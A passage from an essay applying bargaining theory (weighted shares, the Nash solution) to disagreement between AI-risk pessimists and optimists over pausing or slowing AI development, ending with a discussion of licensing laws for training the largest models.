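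In the pause example, the two approaches happen to agree. A government that set the weights by its credences, at 0.25 and 0.75, would go slowly with safeguards. If it instead treated the 63% in the poll as pessimists and everyone else as optimists, the Nash solution with equal exponents would give going slowly a 69% chance and a pause a 31% chance, so the variant without chance would also go slowly. The poll does not really divide people into these camps, and the scores are invented. Still, the result suggests that a compromise with real safeguards may be easier to justify than either extreme when people disagree about whose weights to use, provided that both camps think well enough of the safeguards.

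Some people would reject shares altogether and argue that nobody may expose others to a risk of death without their consent. The fallback would then be a pause, and developers would need the consent of everyone at risk. But this rule would let one pessimist block something that nearly everybody wants, and societies do not apply it to cars or power stations. Others argue that people may build what they like until someone proves harm, which makes proceeding the fallback and gives the optimists the veto. Shares avoid both extremes, but they need their own defence, because someone who believes in either right will think the parties are bargaining over something one of them already owns.

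A notional bargain also binds nobody. The companies never agreed to give the pessimists a quarter of the decision, and calculating a bargain will not stop a laboratory from training its next model. Whoever chooses the scores and shares also gains power, and could use the method to present their own preference as a fair compromise. The calculation is more useful as a benchmark. An official can work out what the camps would have agreed to if each had a defensible share of the decision, compare that with what the companies have signed, and ask why the two differ. In the example, the difference between real safeguards and an unenforced promise comes entirely from the companies' ability to proceed without permission.

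Legislators could close much of that gap by changing what happens when the camps fail to agree. If a law barred companies from training the largest models without a licence, training would not start without agreement on safety conditions, and companies would have to offer safeguards that convinced the licensing authority. The law would have to avoid giving the other camp a veto, for instance by setting a deadline after which an independent panel decides. But the camps also dispute whether to have a licensing law, and Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation, so for now the optimists can carry on without an agreement.
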